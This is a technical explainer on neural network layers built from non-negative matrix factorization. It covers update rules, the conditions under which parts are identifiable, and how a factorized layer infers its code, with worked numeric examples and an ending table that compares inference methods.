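# Neural network layers built from non-negative matrix factorization, and what they offer for interpretability

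## Non-negative matrix factorization and the dense layer it replaces

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) describes data as sums of parts. Given a table of numbers with no negative entries, such as the pixel brightnesses of many photographs, it finds a small set of patterns, also without negative entries, and how much of each pattern to add for each photograph. A few researchers have turned NMF into a neural network layer, a stage that takes in one list of numbers and outputs another. The layer stores the patterns as its weights, finds how much of each to add to approximate the input, and computes its output from those amounts.

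Researchers offer layers built from non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) as a more interpretable substitute for the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the standard block that holds most of the learnable weights in current networks and that critics often call a black box. Vogel (2023) proposed one such layer, the Predictive Factorized Coupling (PFC) block, in *An NMF-Based Building Block for Interpretable Neural Networks With Continual Learning*. A group at the University of Bremen developed a similar layer from models of the brain.

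### The factorization

NMF starts from a matrix $V$ in which each column is one observation. It looks for two matrices $W$ and $H$, usually much smaller, whose product comes close to $V$:

$$V \approx WH, \qquad V \in \mathbb{R}_{\ge 0}^{M \times N},\quad W \in \mathbb{R}_{\ge 0}^{M \times R},\quad H \in \mathbb{R}_{\ge 0}^{R \times N}$$

Here $M$ is the number of measurements per observation, $N$ the number of observations, and $R$ a number that the analyst picks. For a single column the equation reads

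$$v_n \approx W h_n = h_{1n} w_1 + h_{2n} w_2 + \dots + h_{Rn} w_R$$

Each column $w_r$ of $W$ is a part, also called a basis vector. The column $h_n$ is the code of observation $n$, and its $R$ non-negative entries are the amounts of each part in that observation.

Lee and Seung (1999), in *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization*, used 2,429 photographs of faces, each 19 by 19 pixels, so their $V$ has 361 rows and 2,429 columns. They chose 49 parts. Each column of $W$ holds 361 brightnesses and can be viewed as a small picture, and each column of $H$ holds the 49 amounts that mix those pictures into one face. The two factors together contain about 137,000 numbers, against 877,000 in $V$. To rebuild thousands of faces from only 49 pictures, the pictures must capture something that many faces share.

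For text, Lee and Seung counted how often each of 15,276 words occurs in each of 30,991 encyclopedia articles, and set the number of parts to 200. Each column of $W$ is a list of word frequencies, something like a topic, and each column of $H$ gives the amount of each topic in one article. The factorization represents the article on the Constitution of the United States largely as the sum of a part in which "supreme" and "court" are frequent and another in which "president" and "congress" are frequent.

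Doubling a part and halving its entry in every code leaves $WH$ unchanged. The size of an entry therefore means little unless the parts have a fixed scale, typically set by giving every column of $W$ unit length.

Neither factor has negative entries, so parts can only add, and no part can cancel an excess left by another. This is the usual reason for expecting the columns of $W$ to look like pieces of the data, but Donoho and Stodden's proof that NMF finds the true parts applies only to data that meet certain conditions.

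A lot of data has negative entries, including the signals inside many neural networks. *Convex and semi-nonnegative matrix factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2010) introduced semi-NMF for such data. Only $H$ must be non-negative, while $V$ and $W$ may take either sign. The code is still a list of amounts to add, but a part can now lower some of the numbers, so two parts can partly cancel each other. Vogel warns that this extra freedom may reduce interpretability.

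### Finding the two matrices

The usual measure of misfit is half the squared error,

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} \big(v_{ij} - (WH)_{ij}\big)^2$$

This objective is convex in $H$ when $W$ is fixed, and in $W$ when $H$ is fixed, so a search over either factor alone can't get stuck short of the minimum. It is not convex in both together, so algorithms alternate, improving $H$ a little, then $W$, and repeating. They may settle on a pair of factors that isn't the best one.

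Gradient descent is the plainest method. Each update takes a small step against the slope of the error and then sets any negative entry to zero, an operation that goes by the name relu:

$$H \leftarrow \mathrm{relu}\big(H - \eta_H\, W^T(WH - V)\big)$$

$$W \leftarrow \mathrm{relu}\big(W - \eta_W\, (WH - V)H^T\big)$$

$\eta_H$ and $\eta_W$ set the step sizes. Vogel calls the first line the inference update, because it adjusts the codes to fit the current parts, and the second the learning update, because it changes the parts. Semi-NMF keeps the relu in the first line but drops it from the second.

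Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, a paper of 2000, gave a pair of rules that need neither clipping nor a hand-picked step size:

$$H \leftarrow H \odot \frac{W^T V}{W^T W H}, \qquad W \leftarrow W \odot \frac{V H^T}{W H H^T}$$

The sign $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, and the fraction bars divide them in the same way.

In the rule for $H$, entry $(r, n)$ of the numerator measures how strongly part $r$ overlaps with observation $n$, and the same entry of the denominator measures how strongly the part overlaps with the current reconstruction of that observation. If the overlap with the observation is larger, the ratio exceeds one and $H_{rn}$, the amount of part $r$ in the reconstruction, increases. When $WH$ equals $V$, every ratio is one and the update leaves $H$ unchanged.

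These rules are gradient descent in disguise. Cho (2025), in *Lee and Seung (2000)'s Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, spells out the derivation. Without clipping, the gradient step turns the entry $h_{rn}$ of $H$ into

$$h_{rn} - \eta_{rn}\, w_r^T (W h_n) + \eta_{rn}\, w_r^T v_n$$

and only the middle term can drag the result below zero. Now give every entry its own step size, $\eta_{rn} = h_{rn} / \big(w_r^T (W h_n)\big)$. The middle term becomes exactly $-h_{rn}$, cancels the first, and leaves the multiplicative rule. What remains is a product of non-negative numbers, and such a product, as *Audible Networks* (2025) also notes, can never be negative. There is a side effect: an entry that starts at zero stays there whatever the data look like, so in practice people start from strictly positive values.

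Lee and Seung proved that these updates never increase the error, even though the step sizes need not be small. They constructed a simpler quadratic function that lies on or above the error everywhere and touches it at the current point. The multiplicative step moves to the minimum of that function, where the error can be no higher than before.

A small example shows how the two updates behave. Take the parts $w_1 = (1,1,0)$ and $w_2 = (0,1,1)$, an input $v = (2,1,0)$, and starting amounts of 1 and 1. With a step size of one third for the gradient rule, both rules first move to 1 and 0.33. The gradient rule then moves to 1.22 and 0.11. Its third step would make the second amount slightly negative, so relu sets it to zero, and the first amount then climbs towards 1.5. The multiplicative rule moves to 1.29 and 0.20, then 1.39 and 0.12, and then shrinks the second amount by a third or a little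 more at each step without ever reaching zero. Ordinary least squares allows negative amounts and gives 1.67 and −0.33. Its squared error is lower, 0.33 against 0.5 for the non-negative solution, but it subtracts the second part and so gives the third pixel a negative brightness.

The multiplicative rules in this form require $V$ and $W$ to have no negative entries, because otherwise the ratio may be negative. The clipped gradient rule does not need this condition, and Vogel's block uses a version of that rule. Lee and Seung also derived rules for a second measure of misfit, a generalized Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another), and the Bremen layers build on those rules.

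### What an MLP computes

An MLP consists of two dense layers with a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them:

$$h = \sigma(W_{xh}^T x + b_h)$$

$$y_{\text{pred}} = W_{hy} h + b_y$$

A dense layer multiplies its input by a full matrix of weights, which can be positive or negative, and adds a constant vector, the bias. It then applies a nonlinearity $\sigma$, commonly relu, to produce the vector $h$. This vector plays a role like that of the code in NMF, but an MLP computes $h$ directly from the input in one pass, whereas in NMF the input is approximately a function of $h$, so one has to solve for $h$.

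Column $i$ of $W_{xh}$ contains the weights of hidden unit $i$ (one entry of $h$). It has the same length as an input, so if the inputs are images, we can display it as a picture, just as we display a part. The picture need not resemble anything in the data, for two reasons.

One reason a dense layer is hard to interpret is cancellation. A hidden unit computes a weighted sum, and weights of both signs let it respond to a difference between patterns. To help tell a handwritten 3 from an 8, a unit might have positive weights where only the 8 has ink and negative weights somewhere else, and the resulting pattern of weights looks like neither digit. In the second layer, two strongly active units may also push the same output in opposite directions, so neither can be understood alone.

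The other reason is how the network is trained. Backpropagation, the standard procedure, traces the error in $y_{\text{pred}}$ back through the network and adjusts every weight to reduce it. No term in that error compares the input with $W_{xh}h$, the sum one would get by treating the columns as parts. Vogel illustrates this with an MLP that has no biases. The columns of $W_{xh}$ are the training inputs, scaled to unit length, and the columns of $W_{hy}$ are the matching targets. The function $\sigma$ keeps only the $k$ largest values and rescales them to sum to one. For an input of unit length, this MLP picks out the $k$ most similar training examples and outputs a weighted average of their targets. Every weight is readable at first because every column is an example, but ordinary training does nothing to keep the columns tied to those examples or the weights readable.

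### Whole examples and parts

The classifier hidden in that construction is the $k$-nearest-neighbours method, about the most readable one there is. It stores the training set and predicts from the stored examples closest to the new input. Vogel writes the case $k = 1$ in matrix form by stacking each target $y_n$ on top of its input $x_n$ to make one column of $W$:

$$\begin{bmatrix} y_{\text{pred}} \\ x_{\text{pred}} \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} W_y \\ W_x \end{bmatrix} h$$

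The vector $h$ has a 1 at the position of the best match and zeros elsewhere. The lower half of the product is then the matching stored example, and the upper half is that example's label. After a wrong prediction, one can look at the example to see what the input was mistaken for.

Nearest-neighbour methods compare each input with stored patterns, called prototypes, each of which is a whole example. Learning vector quantization, a related method, adjusts its prototypes during training, but they still represent whole examples.

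The PFC block keeps the stacked equation but lets $h$ hold any non-negative values. It finds them from $x$ alone by repeating the inference update until the values stop changing. The columns of $W$ become learnable, and the designer chooses how many there are. Each column links a part of the input, in $W_x$, to a contribution to the output, in $W_y$. Vogel still calls the columns prototypes, specifically parts-based ones.

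Parts can cover the same inputs with fewer columns than whole prototypes. If faces varied only by ten kinds of eyes and ten kinds of mouth, prototypes would need a hundred columns to cover them and parts would need twenty. Parts also suit backpropagation, because the amount of each part changes gradually with the input and the weights, whereas the choice of a single nearest neighbour jumps from one example to the next and has no useful gradient. But parts are harder to interpret, because someone has to look at each fragment and decide what it is, without the label and context that come with a stored example.

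### Built in, or fitted afterwards

Researchers also apply NMF to networks that contain no NMF layer. In this post hoc factorization, they record a trained network's activations (the numbers that its layers pass on) over many inputs and factorize the record. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists this method among the techniques for extracting features from trained networks and explains that such work has largely relied on semi-NMF because activations can be negative. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) uses semi-NMF on the MLP activations of language models to find groups of neurons that together form a feature. *FACE* (2025) factorizes the non-negative activations of image classifiers into concepts.

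A factorization fitted to a network after training plays no part in computing the network's outputs. Its reconstruction of the activations can have a small squared error and still produce a different prediction when passed through the rest of the network. *FACE* addresses this weakness by adding a penalty to the NMF objective for any divergence between the classifier's predictions from the original and reconstructed activations.

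A PFC block needs no such penalty. Its output is $W_y h$, and the input affects the output only through $h$, so the amounts in the code are the ones the block used. The parts may still mean nothing to a person, and any dense layers elsewhere in the network are as opaque as before. Post hoc factorization also has a large practical advantage, since it works on networks that are already trained.

### Origins

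Paatero and Tapper (1994), in *Positive matrix factorization*, introduced the method as a variant of factor analysis. According to Sapper and colleagues (2025), in *Positive matrix factorization of large error-weighted mass spectrometry datasets*, they objected to the standard tool, the singular value decomposition, because it produces negative values, which are hard to read as chemical concentrations when looking for sources of air pollution. Lee and Seung's 1999 paper made the idea widely known as non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). Vogel's *Positive factor networks* (2008) joined several factorizations into larger models, intended mainly for audio because the spectrogram of a mixture is often close to the sum of the spectrograms of its sources. These networks used NMF updates for all inference and learning, without backpropagation, and Vogel later acknowledged that they could not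 compete on supervised tasks. The Bremen line began in 2007, when Ernst, Rotermund and Pawelzik described networks of randomly firing neurons in which each group of neurons holds non-negative amounts that reconstruct its input, and updates them with each spike. These networks had only local learning rules until Rotermund and Pawelzik (2019), in *Back-Propagation Learning in Deep Spike-By-Spike Networks*, derived a form of backpropagation for deep versions and reached about 99.3% accuracy on MNIST, a standard test of handwritten digit recognition. Rotermund, Nouri and colleagues trace their later, non-spiking NMF networks to that learning rule and to a convolutional spiking network from 2023; *Interleaving cortex-analog mixing improves deep non-negative matrix factorization networks* (2025) continues the series. The PFC block, also from 2023, takes its stacked equation from Vogel's networks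 and adds backpropagation. In both lines, NMF updates still produce the code, but backpropagation now trains the weights.

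## When non-negativity yields parts and when it does not

The weights of a factorized layer are easier to read than those of an MLP only if the layer's parts mean something to a person. Purely additive parts looked like pieces of the data, as expected, for Lee and Seung's face photographs, but not for some other images. Mathematicians have since worked out when a factorization has only one solution.

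### Three methods on the same faces

Lee and Seung compared NMF with two older methods on their photographs, using 49 patterns for each. All three approximate $V$ by a product $WH$ but place different constraints on the two matrices.

Vector quantization requires each code to have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so its patterns were whole faces. Principal component analysis allows entries of either sign but requires the patterns to be perpendicular. Its patterns also covered the whole image, some of them resembled distorted faces, and every face was a mixture of all of them, with much cancellation. NMF produced small patches that showed several versions of mouths, noses and other features in different places and shapes. Many entries of $W$ and $H$ were exactly zero, so each part covered little of the image and each face used only some of the parts.

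The photographs suited the method. They showed faces from the front, and Lee and Seung had aligned them by hand, so a given pixel showed roughly the same part of the face each time. Lee and Seung had also given every image the same average brightness and contrast. They warned that NMF might not find parts in images of objects seen from very different viewpoints, and they did not claim that non-negativity alone was enough to find parts.

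Two years later, Li, Hou and colleagues (2001), in *Learning Spatially Localized, Parts-Based Representation*, applied plain NMF to the ORL face database and got patterns that spread over the whole face. Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints*, reran both experiments and confirmed both results. Li and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the looser alignment of the ORL images. That makes sense, since a small nose-shaped patch is useful for many faces only if their noses fall on the same pixels. Plain NMF can also find parts in photographs other than Lee and Seung's. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, ran the multiplicative rules on 13,232 larger face images from a third collection, again with 49 parts, and found recognizable pieces of faces.

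Hoyer also applied NMF to small patches of natural scenes, with spots brighter than their surroundings in one channel and darker spots in another. NMF returned round blobs instead of edges and lines, the usual building blocks of such images.

### Setting the sparseness by hand

Hoyer's remedy was to let the user decide how concentrated the parts should be. He measured the concentration of a vector $x$ with $n$ entries by

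$$\text{sparseness}(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \big(\sum_i |x_i|\big) \big/ \sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

The sparseness measure is 1 if only one entry is non-zero and 0 if all entries are equal. Lee and Seung's images have 361 pixels, so a part that is equally bright on $k$ pixels and dark elsewhere has sparseness $(19 - \sqrt{k})/18$. A sparseness of 0.8 corresponds to a part of about 21 pixels, and 0.2 to one of about 237 pixels, or two thirds of the image.

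The user can fix the sparseness of the columns of $W$, the rows of $H$, or both. After each gradient step, the algorithm replaces every constrained vector with the closest non-negative vector that has the required sparseness.

On Lee and Seung's photographs, Hoyer fixed the sparseness of the parts at 0.8, slightly above the level plain NMF reaches, and got local parts much like theirs. When he fixed it at 0.2, the parts spread over the face. He also got whole-face patterns when he left the parts unconstrained and set the sparseness of the rows of $H$ to 0.8, so that each part was active in only a few images. A part that appears in fewer images has to represent more of the face in each one. On the ORL faces, the parts changed from global to local as he raised their sparseness from 0.5 to 0.75. For the natural scenes, he constrained $H$ instead, at a sparseness of 0.85, and the parts changed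 from blobs to edges and lines.

All of these runs were non-negative, so non-negativity can't explain why some produced patches and others produced whole faces. On the ORL images, the result depended on the sparseness level Hoyer chose, so the local parts he obtained are weak evidence that the data consist of local parts.

### A two-pixel example

Images of two pixels are enough to show what non-negativity leaves open. Let the data be $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, and look for two parts. There are at least two exact answers:

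$$\begin{bmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}$$

In the first product, $W$ is the identity matrix, so the parts are single pixels and each image is a mixture of them. In the second, $W$ is the data itself, the parts are whole examples, and each code selects one of them. Both products use only non-negative numbers and have zero error, so the NMF objective does not favor either. There are infinitely many solutions between them, because the parts $(1,t)$ and $(t,1)$ work for any $t$ from 0 to one half.

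The reason is visible in a plot of one pixel's brightness against the other's, where each image is a point and each part is a ray from the origin. Non-negative combinations of two parts fill the wedge between their rays. This wedge must contain all the data and stay inside the quadrant where both brightnesses are non-negative. There is a gap between each of the points $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ and its nearest axis, and one ray can lie anywhere in each gap.

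Now add the images $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. They lie on the axes and close the gaps. The parts $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ no longer work, because

$$(1,0) = \tfrac{2}{3}\,(2,1) - \tfrac{1}{3}\,(1,2)$$

and the second amount is negative. Only the single pixels remain.

They remain up to scale and order. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$WH = (WQ)(Q^{-1}H)$$

and every $Q$ that keeps both factors non-negative gives another valid answer. A $Q$ that merely reorders the parts, or multiplies each by a positive number, always does so. Researchers disregard these cases and call a factorization unique, or identifiable, if it has no other alternatives. The ambiguity of order still matters in practice: part 17 of one training run need not correspond to part 17 of the next, so anyone comparing two runs must first match up their parts.

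### Conditions for a unique answer

*When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (Donoho and Stodden, 2003) extends the wedge picture to any number of pixels. If every pixel is above zero in every image, no image touches the boundary of the non-negative region. With as many parts as pixels, one can then add a little grey to each single-pixel part and still rebuild all the data, so the factorization is not unique. Zeros in the data help, and images of handwritten digits have many zeros when the background is stored as zero.

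Donoho and Stodden then proved uniqueness for a family of artificial images. Each image shows a figure with $P$ movable components, each of which takes one of $A$ positions, and every component in every position counts as one part. The theorem has three conditions:

- Every image is a sum of the parts in non-negative amounts.
- Every part has a pixel that no other part lights up. Donoho and Stodden call this separability.
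- The data include all $A^P$ combinations of positions.

Any exact factorization into $A \cdot P$ parts then recovers the true ones, up to scale and order.

They tested the theorem on 256 drawings of a swimmer with four limbs, each in one of four positions. Lee and Seung's algorithm found all 16 limb positions, but faint copies of the torso appeared in several parts. The torso violates the theorem's conditions because it never moves. For example, every drawing shows the left arm in exactly one position, so an algorithm can attach the torso to all four left-arm parts and still rebuild every drawing exactly.

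In the two-pixel example, each single-pixel part already has a pixel to itself, but the images $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ each contain both parts. The two added images show one part without the other. In Donoho and Stodden's proof, the requirement that all combinations appear serves the same purpose, because it guarantees that every part is missing from enough different images.

Later authors usually apply the word separability to the codes, meaning that for every part, some input contains only that part. In satellite imaging such an input is a "pure pixel", a spot of ground covered by one material. In *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Gillis and Rajkó (2022) state the theorem that a factorization is unique if every part has both a pixel that no other part uses and an input that contains no other part. With only two parts, the converse also holds, which settles the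 two-pixel example. They consider the double requirement rather strong and say that most data sets do not satisfy it.

The sufficiently scattered condition asks for less. The codes have to spread out widely, but none of them has to consist of a single part. Formally, the non-negative combinations of the columns of $H$ must include every non-negative vector $x$ for which

$$x_1 + \dots + x_R \;\ge\; \sqrt{R-1}\,\sqrt{x_1^2 + \dots + x_R^2}$$

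and a further technical condition excludes borderline cases. The vectors that satisfy the inequality form a round cone that just touches every face of the non-negative region. If the columns of $H$ and the rows of $W$ are both sufficiently scattered, the factorization is unique, according to *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017). *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) states the theorem for exact factorizations in which the number of parts equals the rank of $V$.

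*Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) points out that with two parts the condition is no weaker than separability, so it only improves on separability with three or more. Suppose every input mixes two of three parts in the ratio three to one, and all six such mixtures occur: $(3,1,0)$, $(1,3,0)$, $(3,0,1)$ and so on. No input shows a part alone, yet the codes are sufficiently scattered, as they are for any ratio above two to one. If the rows of $W$ follow the same pattern, the factorization is unique even though $V$ contains no zeros. This doesn't contradict Donoho and Stodden's argument about grey, because this example has six pixels and only three parts.

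Checking the condition is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. A simpler test can rule uniqueness out. If all the pixels that one part lights up also belong to a second, larger part, subtracting a little of the smaller part from the larger one and raising the smaller part's amounts to compensate gives another exact factorization. Gillis and Rajkó extend this test to single parts, since the data may fix some columns of $W$ but not others. They add that running an algorithm from several starting points can reveal other factorizations but doesn't generally find all of them.

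Lu, Monsoor and colleagues (2026), in *An Exterior Method for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, compared the factors that different algorithms reached in more than 400 settings and found distinct solutions in only four. However, they treat two solutions as equivalent if a rotation turns one into the other. Because a rotation mixes the parts together, algorithms with equivalent solutions may still have found different parts.

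Parts that mix unrelated things can mislead a reader. Fu and colleagues reproduce a comparison of two methods that each extracted five topics from 1,683 news articles. Latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard topic model with no known guarantee of uniqueness, put "gm", "strike", "jonesboro" and "shooting" in one topic, merging a strike at General Motors with a school shooting in Arkansas. A method built to give a unique answer kept the two stories in separate topics.

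### More parts than pixels

These uniqueness theorems do not cover overcomplete models, which have more parts than pixels, and factorized layers can be overcomplete. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and a layer that takes these digits as input may have 2,000 or 5,000 parts. With 2,000 parts, 784 can each be a single pixel, together forming an identity matrix that reconstructs every possible image, and the other 1,216 can be anything. A low reconstruction error is then no evidence that the parts are meaningful.

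In the earlier paper *Non-negative Sparse Coding*, Hoyer ran a small test of this on images of 3 by 3 pixels, built from ten patterns: the six horizontal and vertical bars and four double bars. With six parts, NMF found the six single bars. With ten parts, one more than the number of pixels, it failed to find even all the single bars. Six bars already rebuild the images perfectly, so four more parts cannot reduce the error. When Hoyer added a penalty on the sum of the amounts in the codes, the method recovered all ten patterns, because a double bar describes some images with one amount instead of two.

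Overcompleteness can also make the code ambiguous, even when the parts are fixed. If the two-pixel images have three parts, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, then the image $(2,1)$ has the exact codes $(2,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$ and every mixture of the two. Small gradient steps from $(0,0,0)$ lead to $(1,0,1)$, while the same steps from $(1,1,0)$ lead to about $(1.67,\,0.67,\,0.33)$. A layer that always starts from the same values will give an image the same code each time, but the choice of starting values helps determine which parts seem to be present. It can also change the prediction, since the output is $W_y h$. Dark pixels reduce this ambiguity. The image $(1,0)$ has only one exact code, because its dark pixel excludes every part that would light it.

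Semi-NMF allows parts to have negative entries, so they can lie outside the quadrant and the wedge can always be made wider. For example, the parts $(1,-0.1)$ and $(-0.1,1)$ rebuild all four two-pixel images with positive amounts, including the two that had made the answer unique. Donoho and Stodden note that requiring only the amounts to be non-negative never determines a unique set of parts.

Training a layer involves more than reconstruction, and some of the other ingredients narrow the choice. Weight decay, a common practice that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, removes unused parts. NMF's learning update changes each part in proportion to how much of it an input uses, so a part that no input uses gets no update and decay gradually shrinks it. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2017) argue in *Nonnegative Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Parts-based Representations Discovery and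 Predictive Model Stabilization* that surplus units in a related network with non-negative weights drop out by themselves as the units compete to explain the data.

Decay helps less in choosing among the parts that a layer does use, because halving $W$ and doubling $H$ lowers the penalty without changing what the parts look like. One can lower a penalty on the codes in the opposite way, by enlarging $W$ and shrinking $H$, which Hoyer prevented by fixing every part at unit length. Even then, the penalty may not favour small parts. In the original two-pixel example, with parts of unit length, the codes add up to 6 when the parts are single pixels and to about 4.5 when they are whole examples, so the penalty favours whole examples. Penalizing the squares of all entries in $W$ and $H$ equally doesn't favour either factorization, because both contain the same two matrices in swapped positions.

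Initialization can determine which factorization NMF finds, but it doesn't make that factorization correct. If NMF starts at either of the two exact factorizations, the error is already zero and the updates change nothing. The multiplicative rules also preserve zeros, so a designer can confine a part to one region of the image by starting it at zero everywhere else. Under the clipped gradient rule, those entries can become positive.

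Training to reduce prediction error can move a layer away from using single pixels as its parts. If $W_x$ is the identity matrix, the code is the image itself, and the output $W_y h$ is a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses. When such a sum can't do the task well, training can lower the error by finding other parts. But any part that helps predict the target lowers the error, whether or not a person would recognize it, so the only way to tell which parts a PFC block has learned is to inspect its trained weights.

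## How a factorized layer computes its output

A PFC block computes its output in two stages. It first solves for the code, which is how much of each part to add together to approximate the input. It then multiplies the code by a second matrix. Most of the differences between this block and an MLP come from the extra work of solving for the code.

### From stored examples to learned parts

Vogel derives the block from nearest-neighbour prediction. Suppose a classifier has stored two images of three pixels, $a = (1,1,0)$ with label A and $b = (0,1,1)$ with label B. Write label A as $(1,0)$ and label B as $(0,1)$, and put each label on top of its image to make one column of a matrix:

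$$W = \begin{bmatrix} W_y \\ W_x \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_y = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_x = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

If $h$ has a 1 for the stored image closest to the input and a 0 for the other, $W_x h$ is that image and $W_y h$ is its label. Choosing a single column this way gives backpropagation no useful gradient.

Vogel knew of no fully differentiable form of learning vector quantization that could serve as a building block. Saralajew, Rees and colleagues (2018), in *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers*, had already described one. Their classification layer measures the squared distance from the input to every prototype $w_k$,

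$$\lVert x - w_k \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 - 2\, w_k^T x + \lVert w_k \rVert^2$$

and turns the distances into class probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates its inputs and rescales the results to sum to one. The term $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is the same for every prototype and cancels. What remains is a dense layer with weights $2w_k$ and biases $-\lVert w_k \rVert^2$, which the prototypes determine. Saralajew and colleagues trained such layers together with the convolutional layers below them, on MNIST and on a set of photographs with 200 classes. They also proposed a convolution that outputs distances to prototypes, for use deeper inside a network.

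So a prototype layer can be differentiable without NMF. But this layer compares the image with each whole prototype separately and cannot represent it as a sum of prototypes. The image $(1,2,1)$ is the sum of $a$ and $b$ and lies equally far from both, so the layer gives each label a probability of one half, as it does for a blank image.

The PFC block solves $x \approx W_x h$ for $h$ and then predicts $y_{\text{pred}} = W_y h$, so the target is used only in the training loss. Because the block allows any non-negative amounts in $h$, the image $(1,2,1)$ has the code $(1,1)$, which rebuilds the image exactly and yields both labels.

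### Solving for the code

To find $h$, the block repeats the clipped gradient step of NMF while holding $W_x$ fixed:

$$h \leftarrow \mathrm{relu}\big(h - \eta\, W_x^T (W_x h - x)\big)$$

The vector $W_x h - x$ is positive where the current reconstruction is too bright and negative where it is too dark. Multiplying it by $W_x^T$ measures how much each part overlaps with those errors. A part's amount rises if the part covers mostly pixels that are too dark, and falls if it covers mostly pixels that are too bright.

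Take $a$ and $b$ as the parts and $(1,1,0)$ as the input. The two products that the update needs are

$$W_x^T W_x = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_x^T x = \begin{bmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

A dense layer with the same weights and no bias would output the scores $(2,1)$. Part $b$ gets a positive score because it shares the middle pixel with the input, although the input is exactly $a$. Starting from $(0,0)$ with a step size of one third, inference gives $(0.667, 0.333)$, then $(0.778, 0.222)$, then $(0.852, 0.148)$, and converges to the correct code, $(1,0)$.

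The step size is $1/L$, where $L$ is the largest eigenvalue of $W_x^T W_x$, the greatest factor by which that matrix stretches any vector. Here $L$ is 3. A step that is too long overshoots. With a step size of 1, the code would jump from $(0,0)$ to $(2,1)$ and back, forever. Vogel estimates $L$ by the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and measures how fast the vector grows.

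Overlap between parts slows the search. In the example, the first step gets the sum of the two amounts right, and each later step only moves brightness from $b$ to $a$, closing a third of the remaining gap. If the two parts had unit length and a cosine similarity of 0.9 instead of 0.5, each step would close only about 5% of the gap, and halving it would take 13 steps instead of two.

Vogel therefore speeds up inference with an adapted version of the Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm (FISTA), which adds momentum. Each gradient step starts from a point $g_k$ a little beyond the latest code, in the direction in which the code has been moving:

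$$h_k = \mathrm{relu}\big(g_k - \tfrac{1}{L} W_x^T (W_x g_k - x)\big)$$

$$t_{k+1} = \frac{1 + \sqrt{1 + 4t_k^2}}{2}, \qquad g_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{t_k - 1}{t_{k+1}}\,(h_k - h_{k-1})$$

The search starts with $t_1 = 1$ and $g_1 = h_0$. The momentum starts at zero and grows with $t_k$. The original algorithm also subtracts a small threshold from every amount at each step, but Vogel leaves out this subtraction.

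After each step, Vogel also rescales the code if its largest entry exceeds the largest entry of the input. This cap keeps the amounts from exploding, but it can prevent a good reconstruction. A faint part such as $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ needs an amount of 2 to rebuild $(1,1,0)$, but the cap limits it to 1.

Researchers use the same update to explain networks that contain no NMF layer. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) factorizes the activations of an image classifier. To find the code of a new image, it computes the ordinary least-squares solution and sets the negative entries to zero, then optionally refines the result with clipped gradient steps. Without the refinement, this may not give the best non-negative code. For the input $(2,1,0)$ and the parts $a$ and $b$, it gives 1.67 and 0, while the best code is 1.5 and 0. The least-squares solution also requires $W_x^T W_x$ to be invertible,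 which is impossible when there are more parts than pixels.

### The multiplicative variant

The Bremen group's layers also hold the weights fixed while they solve for the code, but they minimize a Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the squared error. *Interleaving cortex-analog mixing improves deep non-negative matrix factorization networks* gives the update for the amount of part $r$ as

$$h_r \leftarrow h_r + \varepsilon\, h_r \Big( \sum_i \frac{w_{ir}\, x_i}{(Wh)_i} - 1 \Big)$$

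where $i$ runs over the pixels and $W$ plays the role of $W_x$. The entries of each part add up to 1, all amounts start out equal at one divided by the number of parts, and $\varepsilon$ is normally 1. The update then simplifies to

$$h_r \leftarrow \sum_i x_i\, \frac{w_{ir} h_r}{(Wh)_i}$$

The fraction is the share of pixel $i$'s reconstructed brightness that part $r$ currently supplies. Each step divides the brightness of every input pixel among the parts according to those shares, and the total brightness a part receives becomes its new amount. Because each step distributes all the brightness, the amounts add up to the same total as the input. If the input sums to 1, so does the code, and its entries are proportions in a mixture.

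In the running example, the scaled parts are $a = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$ and $b = (0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, and the scaled input is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$. The amounts of $a$ and $b$ both start at one half. Only $a$ covers the first pixel, so it receives all of that pixel's brightness, and the two parts split the second pixel evenly. The new code is $(0.75, 0.25)$. The next step splits the second pixel three to one, which gives $(0.875, 0.125)$. The table shows the amount of $b$, which should be zero, under each method.

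| Step | Clipped gradient | FISTA | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.099 | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 0.066 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 0.044 | 0 | 0.008 |

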